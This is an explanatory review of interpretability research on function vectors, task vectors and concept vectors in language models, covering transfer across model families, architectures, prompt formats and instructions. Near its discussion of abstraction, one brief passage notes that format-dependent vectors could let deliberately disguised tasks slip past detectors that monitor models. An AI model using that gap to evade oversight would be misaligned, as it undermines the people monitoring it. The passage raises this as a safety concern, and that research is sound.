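| Colour of an object | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Past tense | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Capitalize | 0.86 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Average of 12 tasks | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The largest gap between families is on hypernyms, where the vector scored 0.085 on Llama and 0.902 on Gemma. The gap on capitalization is also large, with 0.030 on Mistral and 0.718 on Gemma. Even with five examples in the prompt, Llama got only 9% of the hypernyms right and Mistral capitalized only 8% of the words, so the vector had almost no performance to restore in either case.

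Some of the low scores with demonstrations are hard to believe, though. Mistral-7B-v0.3 surely knows more than 18% of the world's capitals, and the vector that Da Silva and colleagues built from hundreds of its heads worked on that task. The prompt format or Nadaf's answer matching may have suited Mistral badly. Llama's trouble with hypernyms also depended on wording. The vector scored 0.40 with a prompt written like a function call, but no more than 0.14 with any of the other seven wordings.

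Capitalization on Llama is a better example of a vector doing worse than demonstrations. The model scored 0.86 with five demonstrations and less than half of that with the vector. On Gemma, the score on the same task dropped from perfect with demonstrations to 0.72 with the vector.

In other rows the vector beats the demonstrations. Five examples raised Gemma's accuracy at naming an object's colour only from 0.09 to 0.12, while the vector raised it to 0.52. Averaging over 15 prompts may give a clearer signal than a single prompt does. But the vector's score is also the best of several hundred combinations of layer and strength, while the demonstrations' score comes from a single attempt. More combinations were tried for Gemma, because it has 42 layers and the other two models have 32.

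All of Nadaf's prompts name the task, so the scores are better evidence of how much a vector can help a model that already has a hint than of whether the vector can supply the task alone. The comparison between families is probably more reliable than the absolute scores, because all the models had the same prompts and a similar search.

### Gemma 3 and Qwen3

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, from Google DeepMind, uses Hendel and colleagues' method with few changes. Its main results are for the base versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and it repeats the main analyses on Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion.

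They measured accuracy on queries they hadn't used to choose the layer and accepted only exact matches with the expected answer, so a good synonym or an alternative translation counted as wrong. Both choices are stricter than Nadaf's.

Task vectors worked on 12 of the 14 simple tasks, and the best layers were again in the middle of the models. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. With 32 demonstrations, the models became much better at counting, but vectors taken from those prompts restored less than half of their accuracy in all three sizes of Gemma 3. The method also worked poorly on these two tasks in Qwen3.

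Gemma 3 and Qwen3 both fail at counting, on the same two of 14 tasks, which suggests that something about counting makes it hard to carry in one token's state. If only one family had failed, its training or architecture would be the first explanation to consider.

Gemma 3 has an unusual architecture in which the attention heads in most layers attend only to nearby tokens, and those in the rest attend to the whole prompt. Task vectors worked in all three Gemma 3 models tested. The search for the best layer covered both kinds of layer in the two smaller models, but only the whole-prompt layers in the largest.

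The experimenters also extracted function vectors, as an alternative to task vectors, and describe the results as consistent.

### Models without attention heads

All the models discussed so far use attention heads to move information from the demonstrations to the last token. A state-space model instead processes the prompt in order and updates a fixed-size memory at every token, using a learned rule for what to store and forget. When it reaches the query, it can't retrieve information directly from "big: small" as an attention head could, so any information about the demonstrations has to come from the memory.

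Mamba is the best-known family of this kind, and Mamba-2 is its successor. Each of their layers reads from the memory and adds its output to the hidden state, so researchers can still record, average and insert that output. Wang and colleagues treated it as if it came from an attention head and otherwise followed Todd and colleagues' procedure for scoring heads.

Mamba's heads are only loosely analogous to a transformer's attention heads. Each Mamba layer has a single head, so choosing heads means choosing whole layers. The 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba has so few heads that the top 2% contains none. Mamba-2 has many heads per layer, which makes it more like a transformer in this respect.

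Wang and colleagues also tested two hybrids, which combine both kinds of component:

| Model | Attention heads | State-space heads | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hymba 1.5B | 32 layers of 25 (800) | 32 layers of 1 (32) | Side by side; each layer averages the two outputs |
| Zamba2 1.2B | 6 layers of 32 (192) | 37 layers of 64 (2,368) | One attention layer after every six Mamba-2 layers |

Wang and colleagues compared these four models with two transformers of about the same size, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used 17 recall tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as naming capitals and translating, and 16 tasks that required understanding a passage, such as detecting hate speech or judging the sentiment of a poem. They added each selected head's average output back to that head, rather than adding one summed vector at a single layer, and varied the share of heads selected from 2%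 to 20%. The model had to pick from a list of possible answers, which is easier than producing the answer freely.

On the recall tasks, adding the outputs raised accuracy in both transformers, in Mamba and in both hybrids. The original Mamba has no attention layers, so its result is evidence that the effect doesn't require attention. Mamba's middle layers mattered most, as middle layers do in many transformers.

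Mamba-2 hardly changed when the average outputs of its top heads were added to a prompt without demonstrations. It can learn from examples, though, because demonstrations improved its recall answers as they did those of the other models. Wang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of its top heads with their averages over all tasks of the same type, which removes whatever is specific to one task. This hurt Mamba-2 about as much as it hurt the other models, so these heads do matter when it reads real demonstrations.

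Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba-2 uses its heads for something other than retrieving the task. They suggest that each head may be too small to hold a task, since Mamba-2 splits each layer into many heads. Another possibility is that the heads do hold the task, but it is spread across so many that even 20% of them don't contain enough of it. Mistral needed a large share of its heads on one task, so this wouldn't be unique to Mamba-2. Nobody has tested either explanation.

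In the hybrids, most of the gain came from the attention heads. Adding the outputs of Zamba2's attention heads produced a large gain, while adding those of its Mamba-2 heads produced very little, even though Mamba-2 heads outnumber attention heads by about twelve to one. Hymba's gain also came mostly from its attention heads, but adding their outputs alone produced a smaller gain than adding the outputs of both kinds.

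In Hymba, disabling heads outside the top 20% did more damage than disabling the highest-ranked Mamba heads, so the ranking didn't fully predict the damage. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way each layer averages its attention and Mamba outputs. A layer's attention heads may rank high while its Mamba head doesn't, and intervening on only one of the two then disturbs the average.

Results on the passage tasks were much weaker in every architecture. The gains were small and erratic, Qwen2.5-1.5B got worse, and adding the outputs of the Mamba heads lowered accuracy in both hybrids. The highest-ranked heads for passages mostly differed from those for recall, except in Mamba, which has few heads to choose from. The type of task therefore mattered more than the architecture, at least among these small models.

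The evidence for all of this is limited. Wang and colleagues scored the heads on 25 prompts with one random seed, and none of the models has more than 1.5 billion weights.

### Models that read images

In a model that reads images, a demonstration can be a picture with a question and an answer. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* uses such demonstrations to show relations between objects. Each of four demonstrations consists of a picture, the name of one object in it, and the name of a second object related to the first in a certain way, such as being above it. The query gives a new picture and a new object, and the model has to name the object above that one, though the prompt never includes the word "above".

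One study tested OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, and searched for attention heads only in the part of each model that processes language, where information from the picture has already arrived. Instead of shuffling labels, it used prompts whose four demonstrations each showed a different relation. The answers were still objects in the pictures, but no single relation explained them.

One set of images was synthetic, with cut-out objects placed above, below, left and right of a central one. The other came from GQA, a collection of real photographs with labelled relations. From it they took a spatial set and an "agentic" set, with relations such as holding, riding and wearing. These are the accuracies without any vector, in percent:

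| Model | Synthetic, zero-shot | Synthetic, four demonstrations | Spatial photos, zero-shot | Spatial photos, four demonstrations | Agentic photos, zero-shot | Agentic photos, four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 4.8 | 9.7 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 21.8 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5 | 26.8 | 21.6 | 31.6 | 39.9 | 57.7 |

Each synthetic picture contains six objects, so naming one of the other five at random would be right 20% of the time. Qwen3-VL starts at that level and rises only seven points above it with four demonstrations. OpenFlamingo does worse than a random choice among the objects, which means it often names something else.

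The experimenters report that inserting the vectors improved zero-shot accuracy. But a vector that recovered the full benefit of the demonstrations would raise Qwen3-VL's accuracy by only seven points on the synthetic images and 18 on the agentic photos. The results show that the extraction procedure carries over to models with vision, but they show little about how well, because the models had hardly learned the tasks. Simpler visual tasks might make a better test. The experimenters cite two 2024 studies, by Hojel and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, that found task vectors for tasks such as changing a picture's style or naming an object.

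### Size and instruction tuning

Task vectors seem to work better on larger models. Da Silva and colleagues found that they worked reasonably well on all seven models tested with at least 13 billion parameters, while results for smaller models were less stable. The effect of size is less clear for function vectors. Llama 2 70B recovers far more than GPT-J, but GPT-NeoX doesn't, and Gemma 2 27B did worse than the smaller Gemma 2 models. Da Silva and colleagues didn't test task vectors on Gemma 2 27B, so it isn't one of the seven.

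Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors worked better on average in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, especially when the base version did badly and when the vector included many attention heads. Task vectors mostly worked the same or worse in the instruction-tuned models.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, mean-difference vectors behaved like function vectors. Average accuracy over the 12 tasks rose from 0.47 to 0.68 on Llama, from 0.67 to 0.76 on Gemma and from 0.44 to 0.51 on Mistral. The largest increase was 42 points, for Llama on the task of giving a word's first letter. Better learning from examples doesn't explain these increases, because accuracy with five demonstrations rose only on Llama (0.56 to 0.64) and fell slightly on the other two.

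Perhaps instruction-tuned models need information in the last token's state to answer, and only the task vector destroys it, because it overwrites that state. That would fit the results, but the three kinds of vector also differ in other ways, and no experiment has isolated the effect of overwriting.

### Why the results differ

A new model's family is a poor predictor of whether the method will work on it. Gemma 2 27B was the worst case for function vectors, while Gemma 2 9B had the best average for mean-difference vectors. Task vectors failed notably on Qwen2 7B but worked on three sizes of Qwen3.

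Some of the variation comes from how well the models can do the tasks. Nadaf's two largest failures disappear if the model's score with demonstrations is treated as the most the method could reach, and the vision models had little performance to recover. Differences in competence can't explain the spread that Da Silva and colleagues found, because they had already divided their results by a measure of competence.

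Extraction settings account for more. Part of the full search's gain was luck, but Mistral needed 128 heads on capitals, and that effect is too large to be noise. Negative results with fixed settings are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a usable vector. The 24% of combinations in which the full search still failed are stronger evidence, because function vectors fell short at every layer, strength (up to 64) and head count that Da Silva and colleagues tried.

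Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural pattern among transformers that matched the method's failures. They compared the number of layers and heads, the size of the hidden state, the type of attention, the activation function, the vocabulary and the context length. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 both have 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, and their MLPs and type of attention are the same. They differ mainly in vocabulary and context length, but their scores on hypernyms, capitals and capitalization are far apart. The best evidence that architecture matters comes from Mamba-2, but that evidence is from a single model with 1.3 billion weights.

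Training is the obvious remaining explanation, and also the hardest to test. Newer models often go through a second stage of pretraining on cleaner text. To see whether this matters, Da Silva and colleagues compared published checkpoints of the open model OLMo from the end of each stage and found no significant difference. But they tested a different steering method, which compares a model's predictions at early and late layers, so the result is only weak evidence about function vectors. They also suggest that the amount of training text might matter. GPT-J was trained on about 400 billion tokens, Llama 2 on two trillion and Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion.

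Gemma 2 9B's internal predictions behave unlike those of any other model in the study, but this doesn't stop a vector from working. Its developers trained it partly to imitate another model, and in its early layers it already gives one token a probability close to 1. Mean-difference vectors still work better on it than on either competing model.

Separating these causes would require models that differ in only one respect, such as two copies of the same architecture trained on different data. Da Silva and colleagues say they didn't have the resources for this. Wang and colleagues report the same limitation in their comparison of architectures, since they couldn't control the models' training data.

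### Closed models

None of the studies in the table tests a closed frontier model. The method has to read and change a model's hidden states, and companies that sell access to a model over the internet normally allow neither. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. For models above about 13 billion weights, Da Silva and colleagues needed roughly four hours per task to build a function vector and another two and a half to search for the best settings.

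Companies with closed models could run the experiment on them, but *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, by Google DeepMind researchers, reports results on the open-weight models Gemma 3 and Qwen3, not on Gemini. The largest model in any of these studies has 72 billion parameters, so the published evidence covers small and medium-sized open models.

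## Does the vector still work when the prompt changes?

Todd and colleagues extracted their vectors from prompts that put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output, and mostly tested them on prompts with the same layout. A vector that works only with that layout might represent the layout as much as the task.

Researchers have tested this by inserting a vector from one kind of prompt into another, and by comparing vectors extracted for the same task from several kinds of prompt. The two tests can give different results. For example, a model might form a different antonym vector for each kind of prompt, yet each vector might still trigger antonyms in many other prompts.

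### New layouts and ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues rewrote their GPT-J test prompts in 20 other layouts, such as "x → y" and "Input: x Output: y", and inserted the vectors extracted from the original layout. On the six main tasks, the vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. On shuffled-label prompts, they raised it from 32.3% to 76.2%.

Todd and colleagues call this similar to the original layout's results of 57.5% and 90.8%, but the difference seems larger than that. If accuracy with demonstrations is still 100%, the vector closes 36% of the zero-shot gap, compared with 55% before. The standard deviation also grew from 1.7 points to 16.7, so some layouts probably kept most of the effect while others lost more than half of it.

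All 20 layouts still present a labelled input and ask for an output. Ordinary sentences differ more from the extraction prompts. Here GPT-J had to continue a sentence containing the query word, and Todd and colleagues added the vector at the sentence's last token and again at every token that the model wrote. They counted a success if the right word appeared within five tokens. These are the accuracies with the vector, in percent:

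| Start of the sentence | Antonym | English to French | Capitalize | Past tense | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 55.2 | 51.2 | 94.3 | 49.3 | 82.9 |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 67.7 | 41.7 | 84.5 | 67.2 | 72.2 |
| When I think of x, I usually | 61.1 | 19.0 | 76.1 | 16.1 | 36.0 |
| A story about looking up "x" in a dictionary | 46.0 | 45.6 | 97.8 | 55.8 | 81.1 |
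| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 52.7 | 44.2 | 81.5 | 57.2 | 77.0 |

Without the vector, GPT-J scored between 3.7% and 12.5% on capitalization and below 3% on everything else. The antonym vector, for example, raised accuracy on the first sentence from 1.5% to 55.2%.

Many of these scores are higher than in the question format, where the past-tense vector reached only 19.7%. The looser scoring and the repeated insertion probably explain much of the difference, so the table is good evidence that the vectors still work in sentences, but not that they work better there.

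The last row is the strongest test for antonyms, because the prompt explicitly asks for a synonym. With the vector added, GPT-J wrote that "injure" can be understood as a synonym for "heal", and it gave an antonym instead of a synonym more than half the time. The sentence ending in "I usually" gave the worst score on four of the five tasks. This may be because it is the only one where a verb would naturally come next, although the antonym vector did well there.

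Todd and colleagues tested the country-capital vector on three travel-related sentences, and adding it raised accuracy from between 3.9% and 23.2% to between 56.7% and 72.4%. GPT-J completed "If you ever travel to Italy, you have to visit" with Florence without the vector and with Rome when the vector was added. With the vector, it went on to describe Rome as the largest city in the world. GPT-J makes such mistakes without a vector too, and nobody measured whether the vector makes them more common.

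#### The French vector that keeps going

The demonstrations for the French vector contained only single words. But when GPT-J continued the prompt "The word 'link' can be understood as a synonym for" with this vector added, it gave the right translation, "lien", and then kept writing in French: "et le mot 'lien' peut être compris comme un synonyme". Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captured more than the word-by-word task in the demonstrations.

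The model may have kept writing in French partly because the vector was added at every new token, pushing each one towards French, and partly because a model that has started writing French tends to continue in it. The effect wasn't consistent. After translating "readers" as "lecteurs", GPT-J went back to English. But the Spanish vector also changed words the model hadn't been asked to translate, as in "When I think of shoes, I usually pense sobre zapatos". A vector for translating one word evidently also contains something like "write in this language".

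### Nadaf's 4,032 pairs of templates

*Steerable but Not Decodable* tests mean-difference vectors across far more changes of wording. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks, two in each of four styles: a plain sentence ("The opposite of {X} is"), a function call ("antonym({X}) ="), a question ("What is the antonym of {X}?") and a formal statement ("Antonym relation: {X} maps to").

He extracted a vector from each template and inserted it into zero-shot prompts written in each of the other seven. That makes 56 directed pairs per task, 672 per model and 4,032 over the six models. These are the results on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B for the nine tasks where the vector scored above 10% in its own template:

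| Task | Same template | Other templates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.738 | 0.744 | +0.007 |
| Synonym | 0.357 | 0.316 | −0.041 |
| Country to capital | 0.665 | 0.632 | −0.033 |
| English to Spanish | 0.833 | 0.656 | −0.176 |
| Colour of an object | 0.357 | 0.365 | +0.008 |
| Past tense | 0.892 | 0.793 | −0.099 |
| Plural | 0.845 | 0.887 | +0.042 |
| Capitalize | 0.413 | 0.348 | −0.065 |
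| First letter | 0.357 | 0.340 | −0.017 |

The average loss is about four points. On the two Gemma models, the plural vector lost less than half a point.

English to Spanish lost by far the most accuracy, which Nadaf traces to a few templates that produced weak vectors. More generally, a vector's accuracy in its own template correlated strongly with its accuracy in the others (0.80 to 0.93). Nadaf concludes that failures to transfer mostly come from weak vectors rather than mismatched templates. Some of the correlation may only reflect task difficulty, since a hard task scores low in every template.

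Vectors worked about as well whether or not the two templates had the same style. On base Llama, average accuracy was 0.424 when the styles matched and 0.438 when they differed, and no model showed a statistically significant difference. For example, a vector extracted from a question worked as well on a function call as on another question.

These results are weaker evidence that the vector itself is abstract than they seem, because the templates all name the task and can supply any task information the vector lost.

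The extraction method probably helps too. Each mean-difference vector comes from subtracting between two sets of prompts that use the same template, which should cancel much of the effect of the template's wording. Todd and colleagues extract function vectors without this subtraction, so small losses for mean-difference vectors don't guarantee small losses for function vectors.

#### Similar vectors don't transfer better

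If two templates yield nearly the same vector, either vector should presumably work in place of the other. Nadaf tested this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

A preliminary study of three tasks on one model had found the reverse, that higher similarity went with *worse* transfer (correlation −0.572). But vectors for two of the tasks barely worked, and the correlation disappeared within each task because it came from comparing different tasks.

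With 12 tasks, the overall correlation ranged from −0.20 to +0.13 depending on the model. Nadaf then fitted a regression to predict each transfer's accuracy. The task alone explained between 40% and 59% of the variance, and cosine similarity added at most 1.1 percentage points.

Individual cases show the same thing. Nadaf counted how often two vectors had a similarity above 0.80 but an accuracy below 0.40 after transfer. The rate ran from 35% on instruction-tuned Gemma to 78% on base Mistral. The fixed accuracy cut-off exaggerates the contrast, because base Mistral does badly on many of the tasks anyway, and two almost identical vectors will both fail on a task the model can't do. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a strong vector and a weak one in the same direction score the same.

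So similar vectors can both fail. The converse, that very different vectors can both work, matters for the next experiment.

### One concept in three formats

Nadaf changed the wording of a prompt but always asked for the answer itself. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, University of Amsterdam, February 2026) varies the language and the question format. It uses seven relations, which the researchers call concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals. Each concept appears as open-ended pairs in English, as open-ended pairs in French or Spanish, and as multiple-choice questions in English, where the answer is a letter such as "(d)".

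The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Each concept had 50 prompts in each format, for a total of 1,050.

Opiełka and colleagues built a function vector for each prompt from the attention heads with the highest indirect effects. The vectors for one concept were nearly perpendicular when one prompt was open-ended and the other multiple-choice. But in the large Llama model, vectors for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when their prompts had the same type of format. The format evidently affects the vector much more than the concept does.

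The vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts were changed to require the chosen word instead of its letter. The grouping therefore can't be due only to multiple-choice prompts calling for a letter while the others call for a word.

#### How to find a head that represents the concept

To look for heads that do track the concept across formats, Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It works on one attention head at a time:

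1. Record the head's output at the last token of each of the 1,050 prompts.
2. Compute the cosine similarity for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 pairs.
3. Mark each pair 1 if both prompts show the same concept, whatever their formats, and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks.

The result is high if the head gives similar outputs for the same concept and different outputs for different concepts. Here is an invented example with four prompts, which make six pairs:

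| Pair of prompts | Same concept | Similarity in head A | Similarity in head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Plural open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
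| Antonym multiple-choice, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Head A scores 0.83, the highest possible score with these six pairs. Head B responds to the format and scores −0.62. Neither score depends on whether the head affects the model's answer, which is the main difference from the indirect effect.

The highest-scoring heads barely appear among the top 20 function-vector heads, but the two rankings overlap more further down. In the smaller Llama model, the top-100 lists shared 28 heads, while two random sets of 100 would share about ten, so the two kinds of head aren't completely separate.

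### What concept vectors do when inserted

Opiełka and colleagues sum the outputs of the format-independent heads and call the result a concept vector. To compare it with a function vector, they wrote prompts with three demonstrations of one concept and two of English-to-French translation, followed by a query. Without an added vector, the models usually translate the query into French. Adding a vector should make them apply the other concept.

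For "salty", the large Llama model gave a probability of 49% to the start of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". The next table lists the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, when the researchers inserted antonym vectors from each format.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
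| Multiple-choice | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts made the model output the start of French words for "sweet", such as "sucré" and "doux". The one from multiple-choice prompts mostly made it output an opening bracket, as it would before an answer letter. The concept vector gave the same English answer in all three cases.

Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of *French* translations almost as much as those from French prompts did. They seem to contain a general signal for answering in another language, and the French demonstrations in the prompt determine which language. Todd and colleagues' translation vectors behaved similarly, spreading from the query to the rest of the sentence. The effect was clear only in the two larger models.

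With concept vectors, the language of the answer also comes from the prompt. In a second test, the prompts mixed examples of Spanish antonyms with examples of Spanish-to-English translation. Concept vectors extracted from English antonym prompts moved the model towards the Spanish antonym, which suggests that they represent the idea of an antonym rather than an English antonym specifically.

However, concept vectors did almost nothing on zero-shot prompts. They can strengthen a task that the prompt already shows, but they can't start one, which is the main thing a function vector does. They also gave smaller gains than function vectors when the extraction and test formats matched. The researchers multiplied both kinds of vector by 10 or 15, strengths they chose by a search on antonym prompts, so these are very strong interventions.

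#### Perpendicular vectors can still work

Function vectors from one format may still be useful in another. In the large Llama model, Opiełka and colleagues patched single heads from one format into shuffled-label prompts in another, and some heads had large effects on the answer.

| From | To | Largest average indirect effect of one head |
|---|---|---|
| French open-ended | English open-ended | 0.41 |
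| Multiple-choice | English open-ended | 0.23 |
| English open-ended | French open-ended | 0.22 |
| Multiple-choice | French open-ended | 0.12 |
| English open-ended | Multiple-choice | 0.02 |
| French open-ended | Multiple-choice | 0.01 |

Outputs from multiple-choice prompts helped considerably with open-ended questions. Hardly any outputs from open-ended prompts helped with multiple-choice questions, perhaps because identifying the task as antonyms isn't enough to determine which letter is next to the right word.

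This fits Nadaf's finding that cosine similarity is a poor predictor of transfer. If most of a vector represents the format and a small part represents the concept, two vectors for the same concept could be nearly perpendicular and still share the concept part. Opiełka and colleagues tested a version of this idea by keeping only the three heads that ranked in the top ten for all three formats. Those heads separated the concepts within the multiple-choice format, but their outputs for the same concept were still nearly perpendicular across formats. Any shared part must be small or represented in a way that cosine similarity doesn't detect.

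### Vectors from written instructions

Switching from demonstrations to instructions changes the prompt even more. The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" contains no examples and shares almost no words with a list of countries and capitals. Davidson and colleagues extended Todd and colleagues' method to instructions, using about 50 of the same tasks.

They gave demonstrations to Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, and asked it to write instructions for the task it inferred. For each of the smaller models under test, they kept the five instructions that worked best. The short ones included "Create an opposing term" and "Find Spanish translation".

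An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they needed another way to hide the task. They replaced each instruction with text of similar length and probability: random tokens sampled from the model, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for a different task. They then scored the heads by patching as usual, averaged the effects over the three kinds of replacement, and built each vector from the top 20 heads.

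In the best models, the resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. They worked better in instruction-tuned models than in base models and did poorly on prompts with shuffled demonstrations. The two kinds of vector therefore work best in different settings.

Instruction vectors and demonstration vectors also come from mostly different heads. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had seven heads in common in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and four in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. This overlap is far more than chance, which would give less than one shared head in Llama-3.1-8B, but most of the heads were specific to one kind of prompt. The instruction heads had smaller effects, so the model seems to spread the task over more heads when it reads an instruction.

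#### Swapping the heads

Davidson and colleagues then built two kinds of hybrid vector. They made the first by summing the outputs that the *instruction* heads produce on demonstrations, and the second by summing the outputs that the *demonstration* heads produce on instructions. Both worked less well than the ordinary vectors, but the first kind usually lost less accuracy.

The heads that matter for instructions therefore seem to carry some of the task when the model reads demonstrations, while the demonstration heads are less useful for instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that learning from demonstrations is the more basic ability. Vectors built from unrelated or low-scoring heads did no better than no vector, so the asymmetry doesn't come from summing just any 20 heads.

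Another test inserted instruction vectors from instruction-tuned models into the corresponding base models. Accuracy rose to nearly the tuned version's level in three base models, but the Llama 3.2 models gained nothing or got slightly worse. Where it worked, the base model could already carry out the task once it had the vector, but it probably couldn't form a good vector from an instruction.

The open OLMo 2 models include a version from each stage of training, which makes it possible to see where this ability comes from. Instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and again after preference optimization, which trains the model towards answers that people or other models prefer. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference.

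The evidence covers models with at most 8 billion weights, and Davidson and colleagues ran each condition with one random seed. They also point out that a common representation could exist even though their method doesn't find one.

### What kind of abstraction this is

The vectors are abstract enough to work in prompts unlike the ones they were extracted from. An antonym vector works on new words, in unfamiliar layouts and in sentences that ask for something else. A lookup table of the words in the demonstrations couldn't do that, and neither could a rule such as "copy what followed the last 'A:'".

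A model can form different function vectors for the same task, depending on how the prompt expresses it. Opiełka and colleagues describe the vector as closer to "antonym in multiple-choice format" than to "antonym". They propose writing it as $a(f, \phi)$ rather than $a(f)$, where $f$ is the function and $\phi$ is the format of the prompt. Davidson and colleagues' results suggest that $\phi$ should also include whether the prompt uses demonstrations or an instruction. Nadaf's results suggest that a change of wording matters much less, at least when the new wording still names the task.

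Concept vectors are the best candidate for a format-independent representation, but they can't start a task, so they can't be driving in-context learning in the zero-shot experiments. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads behind concept vectors might detect the task while the function-vector heads carry it out, or might be a backup that the model rarely needs. No one has tested either idea directly.

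The dependence on format is a practical problem for monitoring models. If the same task can appear as several nearly perpendicular vectors, a detector trained on demonstrations could miss the task in a multiple-choice question or an instruction. Davidson and colleagues raise this concern about prompts that deliberately disguise a task, where a detector would be most useful.

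## What does the vector contain, and how does it change the answer?

The simplest explanation is that a function vector contains answer words. Adding the vector for capital cities would then directly raise the probability of "Paris", "Moscow" and other capitals, and the query would only determine which one ranks highest. Alternatively, the vector might trigger a computation in which later layers combine it with the query to produce "Rome" for Italy. In that case, the vector itself might contain no city names.

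If the vector is a list of answer words, decoding it should reveal them, any other vector that boosts the same words should work about as well, and adding the vector only near the end of the model should make little difference. Todd and colleagues tested these predictions, mostly on GPT-J.

### Reading a vector as words

To predict the next token, a transformer normalizes the last token's final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

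$$D(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h))$$

Hidden states have the same size at every layer, so $D$ accepts any of them. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed applying $D$ to the intermediate ones, a technique called the logit lens. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used the logit lens on GPT2-Medium, a 24-layer model. When they asked the model for the capital of Poland, the top word was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" at layer 19.

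A function vector has the same size as a hidden state, so Todd and colleagues could decode it too. These are the top five tokens for some of GPT-J's vectors, next to each vector's zero-shot accuracy:

| Task | Top decoded tokens | Accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid | 83.2% |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones | 47.0% |
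| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy | 48.2% |
| Capitalize | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container | 70.5% |
| English to French | "masc", "embr" and stray symbols | 44.7% |
| Athlete to sport | basketball, football, soccer, baseball, tennis | Little effect |
| Sentiment of a review | positive, negative (each in two spellings), neutral | Little effect |

For most tasks, the decoded words are possible answers. The antonym vector instead decodes to words about opposition, and the three translation vectors (French, German and Spanish) decode mostly to nonsense.

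How well a vector decodes is a poor guide to how well it works. The sentiment vector hardly changes GPT-J's answers at any layer, even though it decodes to exactly the labels the task requires. The French vector makes the model translate 45% of the words, but decodes to nothing a reader could interpret.

### Rebuilding the vector from its words

Todd and colleagues also tried to build a working vector from the decoded words alone. They decoded the function vector $v_t$ into a distribution $Q_t$ over the vocabulary, kept only the $k$ most probable tokens, and searched for a new vector that decodes to the same distribution:

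$$\hat v_{tk} = \arg\min_v \; \mathrm{CE}(Q_{tk}, D(v))$$

Cross-entropy (CE) is lowest when the two distributions agree. The researchers rebuilt the vectors once with the top 100 tokens and once with the whole vocabulary, then inserted them into zero-shot prompts.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
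| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Four of the six vectors rebuilt from 100 tokens did no better than GPT-J usually does without any vector. Poor matching can't explain these failures, because the rebuilt vectors decoded to almost exactly the intended distributions. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector contains necessary information that its top words don't capture.

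That conclusion seems right, but the 100-token test is stricter than it appears. The truncated distribution gives zero probability to the other 50,000 or so tokens, so the rebuilt vector has to suppress all of them, which the original vector never did.

Matching the whole vocabulary restores much of the effect, as the last column shows, but this is weak evidence for the word-list explanation. A vector in GPT-J has only 4,096 entries, so one that reproduces some 50,000 probabilities will be close to a copy of the original, and a close copy works whatever the original's mechanism is. This would explain why the rebuilt French vector recovers almost all of the effect although its top words are nonsense. The copy can lose the original's length, because $D$ normalizes its input, and that may account for part of the remaining shortfall.

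Capitals are the exception, because 100 tokens gave a better result than all the tokens. There are few enough capitals for 100 tokens to cover a good part of the answers, but this doesn't explain why adding more tokens made the result worse. The standard deviations for the two results are 18.5 and 15.1 points, so the difference may be noise.

### Which words does the vector raise?

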